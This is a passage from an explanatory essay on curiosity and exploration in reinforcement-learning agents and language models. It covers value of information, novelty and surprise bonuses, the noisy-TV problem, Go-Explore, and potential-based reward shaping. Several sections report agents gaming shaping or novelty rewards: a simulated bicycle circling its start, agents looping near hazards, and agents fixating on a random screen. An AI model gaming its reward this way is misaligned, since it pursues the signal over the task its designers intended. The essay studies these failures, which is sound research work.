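Such a policy doesn't require any idea of what is under the ground. Suppose one patch in 200 has something worth 1,000 units buried in it, and each dig uses up 3 units. The average dig brings in 5 units, more than it uses, so digging up every patch is worthwhile.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a mind doesn't need boredom to keep trying new things and learning. They imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and can't work out the best recipe in advance. It might spend a million years and the resources of a whole galaxy trying every plausible cheesecake, without making the same one twice. When further improvements became too small to matter, it would switch to the best recipe and eat that one until the end of time, knowing that a human would be bored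 but not caring.

This is the treatment example on a larger scale, and it also assumes that the facts don't change. If bacteria slowly became resistant to the old treatment, the cure system could never settle on it permanently and would have to keep checking, though still for the sake of cures.

Yudkowsky and Soares also predict that an AI which started out with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. This is less convincing, because a system that valued discovery for its own sake would, like Häggström's paperclip maximizer, see losing that goal as bad. The prediction is more plausible for a system that has only a built-in push to explore, such as the one-in-twenty rule, and would do its task better without it. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they also concede that an AI rewarded early in training for random exploration might develop its own instincts and desires about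 information. Whether such a drive would last is a separate question about training.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists curiosity among 23 constraints, a list meant to include only what any general intelligence would need. But in the entry on curiosity, Bakshi says that research has not settled whether intrinsic motivation is necessary or just one way of getting a system to explore, so the listing is not an argument against Soares.

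### The conditions under which curiosity pays

The writer Gwern Branwen goes further than Soares. In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, Gwern argues that curiosity is useful only to some kinds of agents in some environments, and that many machines could do without it. Training produces curiosity if curiosity helps to earn reward, and not otherwise.

Gwern names several conditions, and the treatment example illustrates each. The surroundings must contain something the agent could not have known from the start. If the new treatment's cure rate is already certain, there is nothing to find out. But the surroundings must not be so unpredictable that learning is useless, as it would be if one patient's result did not help predict the next. The agent must be able to act on what it learns, which the system could not do if its owners had fixed every prescription in advance. It must live long enough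 for the gains from learning to make up for the losses, and three patients were too few for that. It also needs a memory, since a system that forgot each result would gain nothing from the experiment.

Animals often meet these conditions, partly because each one has to learn almost everything for itself. A kitten plays because nobody can copy an adult cat's skills into its brain. Engineers can copy a trained network into every new robot cat, so each robot would only need to adjust to small differences in its body.

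Machines can also get the benefits of exploration in other ways. Robots can share experience, so that what one learns by accident is available to all of them. Machines can also practise in simulation or learn from records of what humans have done, including videos of people doing foolish things. Or they can act at random some of the time, which Gwern says works surprisingly well.

In *posterior sampling*, the strangest alternative, each copy of a system picks one hypothesis at random, favoring likelier ones, and acts as if it were certainly true. Suppose 100 clinics each run a copy of the cure system. At first, a randomly drawn cure rate for the new treatment has a 40% chance of being above 60%, so about 40 copies prescribe the new treatment and 60 prescribe the old one. The clinics then pool their results and draw again. A pooled record of one cure would raise the chance to 64%, while a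 record of one failure would lower it to 16%. The clinics explore efficiently as a group, but none of the copies is curious. Gwern compares such agents to closed-minded fanatics, who teach the others something useful whether they succeed or fail.

Learning from human records has a limit when the goal is to discover something new. People's curiosity produced many of those records, so a machine that learns from them may depend on curiosity without having any. And when nobody can cure a disease, the records don't contain the answer. A person or machine then has to run an experiment whose result isn't known, though they may do so only because patients need a cure.

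### Problems too large or too strange to calculate

The treatment example can be worked out by hand, but real searches are too large for that. Villar and colleagues give a formula for the number of calculations needed. With three treatments, looking 100 patients ahead, the standard method for finding the best policy takes about 1.1 billion. The Gittins index needs fewer than 5,000 because it rates each treatment separately.

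But the theorem that makes the index optimal requires the options to be independent, which they aren't if a chemist can learn about similar compounds by testing one. The theorem also doesn't cover trials with a fixed number of patients, for which Villar and colleagues use the closely related Whittle index. Scully and Terenin show that policies based on the Gittins index can still do very well in problems where it is not optimal.

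Villar and colleagues simulated trials of 148 patients with two treatments that succeeded 30% and 50% of the time. Assigning patients at random produced 59 successes on average. Using the Gittins index produced 70, close to the 74 expected if every patient had received the better treatment. A shortcut that takes little computation, adding a bonus for treatments tried on few patients, produced 66. This bonus is a simple built-in push to explore. A rule with no deliberate exploration, which always picked the treatment with the best record so far, produced 68, but its results varied much more from trial to trial, as expected of a rule that can get stuck with the worse treatment.

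A system that cannot calculate the exact value of information needs some shortcut, and a built-in push to explore is one of several. None of these shortcuts requires the system to value knowledge for its own sake.

In the same simulations, though, the random design detected that one treatment was better in 81% of trials, while the Gittins index did so in only 36%, because it soon stopped giving patients the treatment that looked worse. A medical researcher would want a more reliable answer. The system learns too little because its goal leaves out everyone treated after the trial. Adding some curiosity could make up for this, but if the goal included thousands of later patients, the system would have reason to test for longer without it.

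A second objection is that the most important discoveries pay off in ways nobody can estimate. An operations researcher in the LessWrong discussion *value of information four examples* notes that decision analysis usually assumes a complete and unbiased model of the situation. Choosing a career doesn't fit that assumption, because listing the options may be harder than picking one, and people can't predict much about what their research will show before they start. The researcher thinks value of information is still useful in such cases, mostly for deciding when to stop looking.

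The policy for odd patches of ground answers part of this objection, since it relies on how often past investigations found something useful and doesn't require predicting any particular find. But it works badly when finds are rare and extremely valuable. Suppose only one patch in 10,000 hides anything, but the find is worth 100,000 units. The average dig brings in 10 units and uses up 3, so digging is well worthwhile. Yet a system that has dug up 500 patches has a 95% chance of having found nothing, and may sensibly conclude that it should stop. A creature with an inborn urge to dig would keep going and do better on average, if evolution had tuned the urge over far more digs than one animal could make.

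This is a good argument for a built-in push to explore in some environments. It does not show that the system must value discovery, because the benefit comes from the digging, and a fixed rule or a better initial estimate of the odds would produce the same digging.

Deutsch would object that these calculations assume somebody has already listed the options. The example includes two treatments, and the calculations can't produce a third. That is true, but wanting to discover a third treatment won't produce one either. Thinking of a new treatment takes an ability, and the mathematical results of 2026 show that a system can have that ability while working on a problem people assigned it.

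### Agents that learned to explore from task reward alone

Everything so far concerns what a system could do in principle. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested whether training that rewards only success at a task produces a system that explores. They trained a small language model to choose between three simulated slot machines, each with its own hidden probability of paying out. The payouts were the model's only reward. The odds stayed the same for 30 rounds on average and then changed.

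On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge of the odds scores 1, the model scored 0.70. Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, scored 0.61. A rule that usually picks the best machine so far but sometimes picks one at random scored 0.50.

Rentschler and Roberts then removed the conditions they thought exploration depended on. When the odds changed after every round on average, the score fell to 0.04, about the same as random play. When the model could remember only a very short part of its past, the score was −0.05. The same thing happened in a small maze, where the model had to find a goal and earned more for reaching it quickly. Both conditions, a world stable enough for learning to be useful and a memory to keep what one has learned, are among Gwern's.

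A third result surprised the researchers, who had expected exploration to disappear if training gave the model credit only for the current round, since the benefit of exploring usually comes later. With the slot machines, this change made no appreciable difference, though in the maze the score fell from 0.67 to 0.41. To explain why exploration persisted, they suggest that the model's estimates vary between situations almost as if it were drawing them at random from the plausible payoffs, which would imitate posterior sampling, but they have not established this theoretically.

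The model in the experiment learned from records of games in which a program had chosen every action at random. It therefore needed no reward for curiosity, but its training still relied on the program's exploration.

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on experience it gathered itself. The model had up to three attempts at each task and wrote notes to itself between them. Training rewarded success on any attempt, but success on the second attempt counted for 60% as much as success on the first, and success on the third for 36%. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model by ordinary reinforcement learning, which treats each attempt separately.

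In the puzzle game Minesweeper, the model trained across attempts won 44% of games on its first attempt, while the best of these copies won 52%. By the third attempt, the model had won 74% and the copy 55%. On a simulated shopping site, the model also started behind, at 68% against 73%, and finished ahead, at 89% against 75%. In both tasks it had less success early but gained more later, as the cure system did with four patients. When Jiang and colleagues put more weight on later attempts, the model explored more, which helped in Minesweeper but not in every task.

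Varied attempts alone did not make the model successful. Before any of this training, its attempts were the most varied, but it won fewer than 5% of Minesweeper games on the first attempt. Ordinary training made it more successful but also more repetitive. Training across attempts preserved more of the variety than ordinary training did, and the model made better use of it.

Adding a reward for novelty does not always help. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compares two versions of an agent that answers questions by retrieving paragraphs. One earned reward only for correct answers, while the other also earned a small bonus for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved. The version without the bonus gained more new abilities, but the comparison isn't quite fair because a hardware problem ended the other version's training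 after 700 of 1,000 steps. The bonus also had little to add because the original model already tried 40 to 45 different series of searches per question.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports the opposite result. In its experiments, agents had a separate period to explore their surroundings before they began a task. Agents trained only on tasks usually gained little or nothing from this period, and some did worse. Agents that were also trained to explore, with a reward for how much they covered, used the period better and improved at the tasks themselves.

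These results conflict less than they seem to. Jiang and colleagues' model didn't learn to make much use of repeated attempts from ordinary task training either. It learned to do so when its training included early attempts that could improve later ones and gave it credit for the improvement. Task reward can teach a system to explore, but only if exploring leads to more reward during training, as one would expect from Gwern's conditions.

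The system also has to succeed sometimes, or it has nothing to learn from. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), language models explore during training mainly through randomness in the choice of each word, and the chance of finding a correct solution shrinks exponentially as the solution gets longer. If a model had an even chance of getting each step right, it would complete a 20-step solution about once in a million tries. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) cites evidence that training on such rare rewards tends to refine solutions the model could already produce. It proposes having the model write down a range of strategies before it acts, so that its attempts differ in their plans as well as their wording. Other researchers reward novelty itself during training, which gives a system something to learn from before its first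 success.

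## Why are some machines given a reward for curiosity, and what does it do?

Researchers usually reward novelty when the reward for the task is too rare to learn from. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a virtual maze of nine rooms in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the last room and nothing for anything else. Agents trained on that reward alone never reached the last room, while agents that also earned a reward for surprise usually learned to reach it every time.

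The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard test of curiosity rewards. The player crosses rooms full of traps, collecting keys and opening doors. The first level has 24 rooms, and even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between some rewards. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent pressing buttons at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and gets out of the first room once every few million.

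### Three formulas for novelty

The simplest *curiosity reward*, or bonus, depends on how often the agent has been in a state before. On the *N*th visit, the algorithm adds β/√*N* to the task reward, where the constant β sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus on the fourth visit is half as large as on the first, and on the hundredth it is a tenth as large. The formula uses a square root because uncertainty about an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N* after *N* observations. The bonus is thus a rough substitute for the value of information, but it does not depend on whether the information would help with the task.

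Counting works badly for video games because exactly the same screen hardly ever appears twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. A statistical model estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. If it gives a screen probability ρ before the agent sees it and ρ′ just afterwards, the pseudo-count is

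N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If one more sighting raises the screen's probability from 2% to 3%, the pseudo-count is about 2, so the screen is still nearly new. If the probability rises only to 2.01%, the pseudo-count is 196. Bellemare and colleagues used a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new screen and about 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 100. Their agent learned to get through 15 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and one run reached 6,600 points, when most published agents averaged close to zero.

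Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded surprise instead. One neural network turns each screen *s* into a list of numbers, φ(*s*). Another predicts the next list from the current one and the agent's action. The bonus is proportional to the squared distance between the prediction and what actually happens:

bonus = (η/2) ‖φ̂(*s*<sub>t+1</sub>) − φ(*s*<sub>t+1</sub>)‖²,

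where φ̂ is the prediction and η is a constant. As the second network learns how a room behaves, its errors shrink and the room stops paying.

Pathak and colleagues wanted to keep the agent from spending its time watching leaves move in a breeze, which nobody can predict pixel by pixel. They therefore trained the first network to infer, from two successive screens, which action the agent had taken between them. Moving leaves don't help with that, so φ can leave them out.

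Burda and colleagues introduced *random network distillation* (RND), which computes a curiosity bonus without predicting the future. It uses a network *f* whose settings are random and never change, so its output for a screen *x* is a meaningless list of numbers. A second network, f̂, trains to copy that output on the screens the agent visits. The bonus is the copying error, ‖f̂(*x*) − *f*(*x*)‖². Since f̂ copies well only on screens similar to those it has trained on, a large error indicates an unfamiliar screen.

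None of these formulas includes the task, so each bonus works like a drive during training, whether or not the trained agent values novelty for its own sake.

### What the bonuses achieved in games

Burda and colleagues compared RND with a surprise bonus and with ordinary training on six games in which rewards are rare. These are the average scores at the end of training:

| Game | No bonus | Surprise bonus | RND bonus | Average human |
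|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

RND was the first method to beat the average human at *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. It made a large difference in three of the six games and little or none in the others.

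Even in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent rarely finished the first level. The level has six locked doors but only four keys, each of which works once, and the last room is behind two of the doors. To finish, the agent must leave two easier doors shut and save their keys for the last two. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the points the agent lost by doing so, so the agent found this plan only occasionally. RND helps an agent explore the immediate consequences of an action, but not carry out a long plan whose benefits come much later.

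Once the agents had collected all the points they knew how to get, they also behaved oddly, jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that the agents kept getting a bonus for such dangerous moments because these stayed rare in their experience. One would expect this behavior from a built-in drive to explore when exploring no longer helps with the task.

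Some of this progress may have come from other differences between the systems rather than from the bonuses. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested several bonuses with the same learning algorithm. The newer bonuses did not significantly improve scores on *Montezuma's Revenge* or other hard games. On easier games, agents with a bonus sometimes did worse than agents that made an occasional random move. Better bonuses followed. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) reports beating both RND and Pathak and colleagues' method on the ten Atari games where exploration is hardest.

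In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues also trained agents on surprise alone, in 54 environments, without points or any signal that a game had ended. One version scored more than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, the patterns become less predictable as bricks disappear, so an agent looking for surprise scored points by accident. It also learned to stay alive, because dying took it back to a starting screen it already knew. When curious agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, their rallies grew so long that the game's software broke down.

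In a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents scored lower than a random player. Burda and colleagues think curiosity worked in other games partly because designers build games so that seeing new things leads to points. Chemistry isn't designed that way, and the most unfamiliar compound need not be any closer to a cure, so good scores from curiosity alone in games are weak evidence that it would work in research.

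### The noisy television

A reward for surprise can also trap an agent. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 at random. The best prediction is 1/2, which is wrong by 1/2 every time, so the squared error is always 1/4. A new corridor may surprise the agent more at first, but the error falls towards zero as the agent learns its way around. Eventually the screen gives more reward than the rest of the building, although the agent can learn nothing from it. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*.

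Burda and colleagues tested it literally by putting a television in their maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agents learned far more slowly, though some eventually reached the goal consistently. The same thing happened by accident in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The researchers' version of the game sometimes repeats the player's last action at random, so an agent standing near a doorway can't predict whether its next step will take it through. The agent with the surprise bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms, which helps explain its score of 400.

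Pathak and colleagues' method can ignore leaves, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that it remains vulnerable to a television with a remote control, because the agent's actions affect what is on the screen. When *Beyond Surprise* (2023) gave agents a television they could watch at any time, RND's largest bonuses also came mainly from watching it. RND should do better in principle, since the correct output for any given picture never changes, but it still gives a bonus for new pictures, and a random picture is new.

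An older remedy is to reward *learning progress*, the amount by which an observation reduces the error. If the error is *e*<sub>n</sub> before the observation and *e*<sub>n+1</sub> after it, the bonus is *e*<sub>n</sub> − *e*<sub>n+1</sub>. The bonus for the random screen is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, while the bonus for the corridor stays positive as long as the agent is still learning about it. The difficulty is measuring progress efficiently enough for large-scale training.

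*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that better training would not solve the problem, because it also affects agents that maximise their curiosity reward perfectly. The paper's example is a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between inspecting the machine and playing with it. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays off. Playing keeps the display on, and each button press produces random digits and colours. The agent already knows the odds of each digit and colour, so it could generate an equally good random display itself. Inspecting is therefore more informative.

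Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent will always play if it maximises a standard surprise reward, a particular count bonus over any fixed period of at least 64 steps, or its average influence on what it will see next. But rewarding the total information the agent gains about which world it is in always favours the more informative policy, provided there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some chance of being the real one. The failure therefore comes from rewarding novelty or surprise instead of knowledge.

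### Solving the same games by remembering

In 2019, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues at Uber solved the problem of *Montezuma's Revenge* in another way. In their paper, *Go-Explore*, they noted that even agents with curiosity rewards did poorly on the game at the time. They blamed this on agents losing track of promising places they had found, or failing to get back to them because their own exploratory moves took them off course.

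Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached and the best route to each. It picks a place from the archive, goes back there without exploring on the way, and then makes up to 100 random moves. It adds any new places to the archive and repeats the process. To keep the archive small, it shrinks each screen to a coarse image and counts screens with matching images as one place. A second stage then trains a policy to follow the best routes reliably.

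*First return, then explore* (2020), by Ecoffet and colleagues, reports an average of 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method. When the program also kept track of the agent's room, position, level and keys, the average rose to 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million.

This method returned to a place by reloading a saved copy of the game, which isn't possible in many tasks, such as treating a patient. But a version that had to play its way back, with the same extra information about rooms and keys, still averaged 97,728 points.

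Go-Explore still uses novelty to choose where each attempt starts, favouring places it has rarely visited. It gives a place that has come up *C* times in exploration a weight of 1/√(*C* + 1), almost the same formula as the count bonus, but never adds this weight to the agent's reward.

Ecoffet and colleagues compared the two uses of novelty on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. With a count bonus as reward, the robot never succeeded in 2 billion frames of training. Go-Explore, using the same division of the world into places, found successful routes for all four shelves within 20 million frames. Its second stage turned those routes into reliable policies in 99% of runs.

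### Language models that settle on one solution

Language models begin reinforcement learning with a great deal of knowledge, so they often find a first success more easily. But they tend to settle on one way of succeeding. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens when a program marks answers only as right or wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem one way in 60% of its attempts and another, equally good way in 40%. Both earn the same reward, but the first comes up more often, so training reinforces it more. It then comes up even more often, until the model uses the second solution so rarely that training hardly ever reinforces it.

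One sign of this narrowing is a fall in *entropy*, which measures how widely a model spreads probability across possible next words. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports on a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps as it stopped exploring.

The narrowing is severe in models from 2026. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 128 puzzles about colouring the points of a graph, each with several correct solutions. The model tried each puzzle eight times and was right every time, but its eight attempts at a puzzle produced only 1.16 different colourings on average.

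This matters most when people can try many times and keep the best answer. Researchers measure success in this setting with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) describes evidence that a trained model does better than the original on one attempt but worse when *k* is large enough, as one would expect if training only refines solutions the model could already produce. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that training does let the model solve new problems, but that further training on problems it can already solve hides the gain.

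Researchers have tried several bonuses to counter this narrowing. The most common one rewards entropy. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) warns that this becomes risky when an answer runs to thousands of words, because the bonus also makes countless nonsensical words more likely and can push the model towards choosing words at random. The bonus in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) works more like a visit count, favouring final answers the model has rarely given, and it improved pass@k at every *k* tested. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses a bonus that is larger when the model's internal representation of an attempt differs from those of other attempts at the same question.

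Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, adapted RND to language models. They gave the bonus only for correct solutions, because a model could otherwise earn it by writing novel nonsense. These are the average percentages of problems that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved on five mathematics tests:

| Training | One attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
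| Before this training | 43.4 | 73.8 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 45.6 | 74.6 |
| The same, plus the RND bonus | 45.1 | 74.4 |
| Separate explorers and student | 51.8 | 83.0 |

Adding the bonus directly made the answers more varied but slightly less accurate. It also lowered scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning slightly below the original model's. Punjwani and Goldblum point out that a reward for mathematics can't detect this kind of loss, since a model could forget most of Wikipedia and still earn the full reward.

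In the last row, separate copies of the model, the explorers, trained with the bonus. The researchers kept only the explorers' shortest correct solutions to each problem. Another copy, the student, learned from these and then trained on correct answers alone. This process repeated over several rounds, using no more reinforcement learning in total than the ordinary training. The student benefited from the explorers' curiosity reward without receiving one itself. The selection also mattered, because a student that learned from unselected solutions did slightly worse than ordinary training on one of the tests.

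### Can a learner do without the reward?

Language models can also learn to produce more varied solutions without a reward for novelty. d'Aliberti and colleagues' method resembles Go-Explore's archive. It saves one example of each correct solution the model finds and has the model practise all of them equally often. In a very small model, this nearly doubled the effective number of different solutions and raised the chance of success within eight attempts by 90%, compared with one standard method. It also improved both measures in two larger models. But the method can only save solutions the model has already found, so it can't provide the first correct one.

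Easier problems can help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), models worked through problems in an order chosen to suit what they could already do. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, ordinary training lowered the score of a version of Llama 3.1 over 256 attempts by 16.7 percentage points, while the curriculum raised it by 6.7. But ordinary training did slightly better than the curriculum with Qwen3-8B on the 2025 competition.

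The case for curiosity rewards is strongest in Burda and colleagues' maze, where learners regularly succeeded with the bonus and never did without it. But they compared the bonus only with ordinary training there, and an archive or a series of easier mazes might also have worked. Even a random player eventually gets out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Curiosity rewards can greatly reduce the number of attempts a learner needs, which helps when time and computing power are limited, but none of these experiments shows that a learner must have such a reward.

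## Can a drive used in training be kept out of what the system ends up pursuing?

Designers usually add a curiosity reward to help a system learn, but they don't want the trained system to prefer novelty to its task. One solution is a bonus that speeds up training and provably leaves the best policy unchanged. A theorem from 1999 describes exactly what form such bonuses take.

### Bonuses that cancel out

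In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem, Klassen (2016) explains the problem using the example of a bicycle on a short road. The road has four positions in a row, followed by the goal. Moving from one position to the next costs 1 unit in either direction, and riding from the last position to the goal earns 100. Riding straight to the goal from the far end earns 100 − 3 = 97.

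Suppose a designer tries to help by adding 3 units for each of the three moves towards the last position. Riding straight to the goal now earns 106. But each time the bicycle goes one step forward and one step back on the way, it earns an extra (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1 unit. With no time limit, it can repeat this forever, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm saw something similar in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It drove in circles around its starting point.

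The remedy is to subtract as much for a move away from the goal as is added for a move toward it. If the four positions have the values 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal also has the value 9, and the bonus for each move is the change in value, then a step forward and a step back lose 2 units in total, just as they did without the bonus. The total bonus is 9 for every route from the far end to the goal, so it can't affect which route is best.

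Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. Let the *potential* Φ(*s*) be any number the designer assigns to state *s*, and let γ be the discount factor, which means that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. If the bonus for moving from *s* to *s*′ is

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

then any policy that is best with the bonus is also best without it, and the reverse.

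Adding up the bonuses shows why. Over *N* steps, with each bonus discounted according to when it arrives, the total is

(γΦ<sub>1</sub> − Φ<sub>0</sub>) + γ(γΦ<sub>2</sub> − Φ<sub>1</sub>) + γ²(γΦ<sub>3</sub> − Φ<sub>2</sub>) + … = γ<sup>N</sup>Φ<sub>N</sub> − Φ<sub>0</sub>.

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. Without discounting (γ = 1), a loop therefore earns nothing in total. With discounting, if the agent acts forever, the term γ<sup>N</sup>Φ<sub>N</sub> shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ<sub>0</sub>, whatever the agent does. If a run can end in several places, the designer also has to set the potential to zero at each of them, or the agent could gain by choosing where to stop.

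Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from rescaling the rewards, no other kind of bonus is safe in every environment. A designer who knows more about the environment may be able to use others.

A bonus of this form hardly counts as a drive. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with the bonus makes the same updates as one that has no bonus but starts with higher estimates for states with high potential. The bonus is like a hint at the start of training that experience gradually overrides.

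### Why curiosity rewards don't cancel

A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching a new place and never penalizes it for leaving. Suppose four rooms form a ring, and the *N*th visit to a room earns 1/√*N*. The first lap earns 4 units, the second 2.8, and the first hundred about 74. Each lap earns less than the one before, but the total grows without limit. Even if every step also subtracts 0.1 units, each of the first 99 laps gives a net gain. A potential-based bonus without discounting would sum to zero over each lap.

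A designer also cannot derive a potential directly from a curiosity reward, because the 1999 theorem assumes that each state has a fixed potential. A curiosity reward depends on everything the agent has seen so far, so the same room earns less on a later visit. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Forbes, Gupta and colleagues extended the theorem to potentials that depend on the agent's history, and used it to convert ordinary curiosity rewards into a form that does not change which policies are optimal.

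Their method gives the curiosity bonus as usual until the last step of an attempt, then subtracts everything it has given, adjusted for discounting, so the total is always zero. The bonus can still help, because a learner takes a long time to connect its early actions with a penalty at the end. The proof requires that the bonus not depend on the agent's future actions. This is true of most curiosity rewards, but not of rewards for *empowerment*, which is roughly how much influence an agent's actions have on what happens next.

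The simplest version gives the agent a steady stream of bonuses and then a large penalty, which makes the places it reaches late in an attempt look bad. These are often the places it most needs to explore. Forbes and colleagues therefore also subtract the average bonus from each bonus, so that the final penalty is zero on average.

They tested both versions in a small grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. These are the results with the strongest bonus they tried:

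| Training reward | Training steps before the agent reliably reached the goal | Average steps per attempt at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | Never | 634.8 |
| Task plus ordinary novelty bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Task plus converted bonus | Never | 634.7 |
| Task plus converted bonus, average subtracted | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

The agent with the ordinary bonus learned to reach the goal but kept taking longer routes. Converting the bonus and subtracting the average removed much of the extra length and sped up learning. When the bonus was much weaker and discounting was heavier, an agent with no bonus could learn the task, and its final routes were slightly shorter than those of any other agent.

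*Montezuma's Revenge* was much harder. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined the 2024 conversion with the RND bonus in this game, and the agent never scored a point. Discounting caused the failure. If a reward loses 1% of its value with each step, cancelling a bonus of 1 unit from a thousand steps earlier takes a penalty of about 23,000 units. Penalties this large overwhelmed the learning algorithm. Subtracting each bonus one step after giving it kept the penalties from growing this large, but the agent still did significantly worse than one with the ordinary RND bonus.

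They also tried a simpler approach, fading out the curiosity bonus so that it reached zero halfway through training. From then on, only the task reward counted, so the policy that earned the most reward was the one that did the task best. The agent did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

The theorem guarantees which policy is best, but not that a learner will find it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, none of these agents came close to the best policy, so the bonus's effect on their learning mattered more than the guarantee.

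The method that worked best keeps the curiosity bonus and corrects it only when it would change the agent's choice. Suppose one action is worth 10 units to the task and another 8, and the bonus adds 1 unit to the first and 4 to the second. The totals are 11 and 12, so the agent would choose the worse action. The correction reduces the second bonus to slightly under 3. If the second bonus had been only 2, that action's total would have been 10 and no correction would have been needed.

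In practice, the algorithm has to estimate these values while the agent is still learning, and early estimates are poor. Forbes and colleagues therefore phased the correction in during training. Across 20 runs, agents trained this way scored significantly higher than agents trained with the ordinary RND bonus. They still received curiosity rewards at the end of training, but the correction was meant to stop those rewards from outweighing the task. This suggests that designers can keep a drive from overriding a task without removing it, although results from one game are weak evidence.

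### When the designer's goal is not the best reward

All of these methods are meant to preserve the best policy for the task. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) suggests that this can be the wrong aim when the learner has limited abilities.

They separate the designer's goal from the reward the agent learns from. The designer has a measure of success, such as the amount of food the agent eats in its lifetime. A search then tries many reward functions, lets an agent learn from each one, and keeps the one whose agents are most successful. In symbols, the best reward function *r*\* is the one that maximises

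E[*F*(*h*)],

where *F* is the designer's measure, *h* is the history of an agent that learns from *r*, and E is the average over the environments the agent might face. The search includes rewarding the agent for *F* itself, so it can never do worse than that. The question is whether it can do better.

In one experiment, a simulated bird lived for 10,000 steps in a nine-square grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm was at the end of one corridor, and the bird could see it only from the same square. Whenever the bird ate a worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer measured success by the number of worms eaten.

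The search could reward the bird for eating and for choosing an action it had not chosen recently in that square. If the bird had last chosen the action *c* steps ago, the second reward was proportional to 1 − 1/*c*, so it was zero for an action last chosen one step ago and close to the maximum for one last chosen a hundred steps ago.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not tried recently | Average worms eaten |
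|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird acted at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that wandered at random. The rewarded bird planned its moves with a model that used only its current square and its hunger, so the model couldn't represent which corridors the bird had just checked. It kept predicting food where the bird had found it before, and the bird usually got stuck. The best reward put almost seven times as much weight on trying neglected actions as on eating, which made the bird search the corridors systematically.

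This is good evidence that a reward for exploring can serve a goal that does not include exploring. But the bird needed that reward because it could not remember where it had just looked. A bird that could remember would go straight to one of the other two corridors, and then to the last one if necessary. With no reward for novelty, it would average fewer than nine steps per worm on this layout, enough for more than 1,100 worms in a lifetime.

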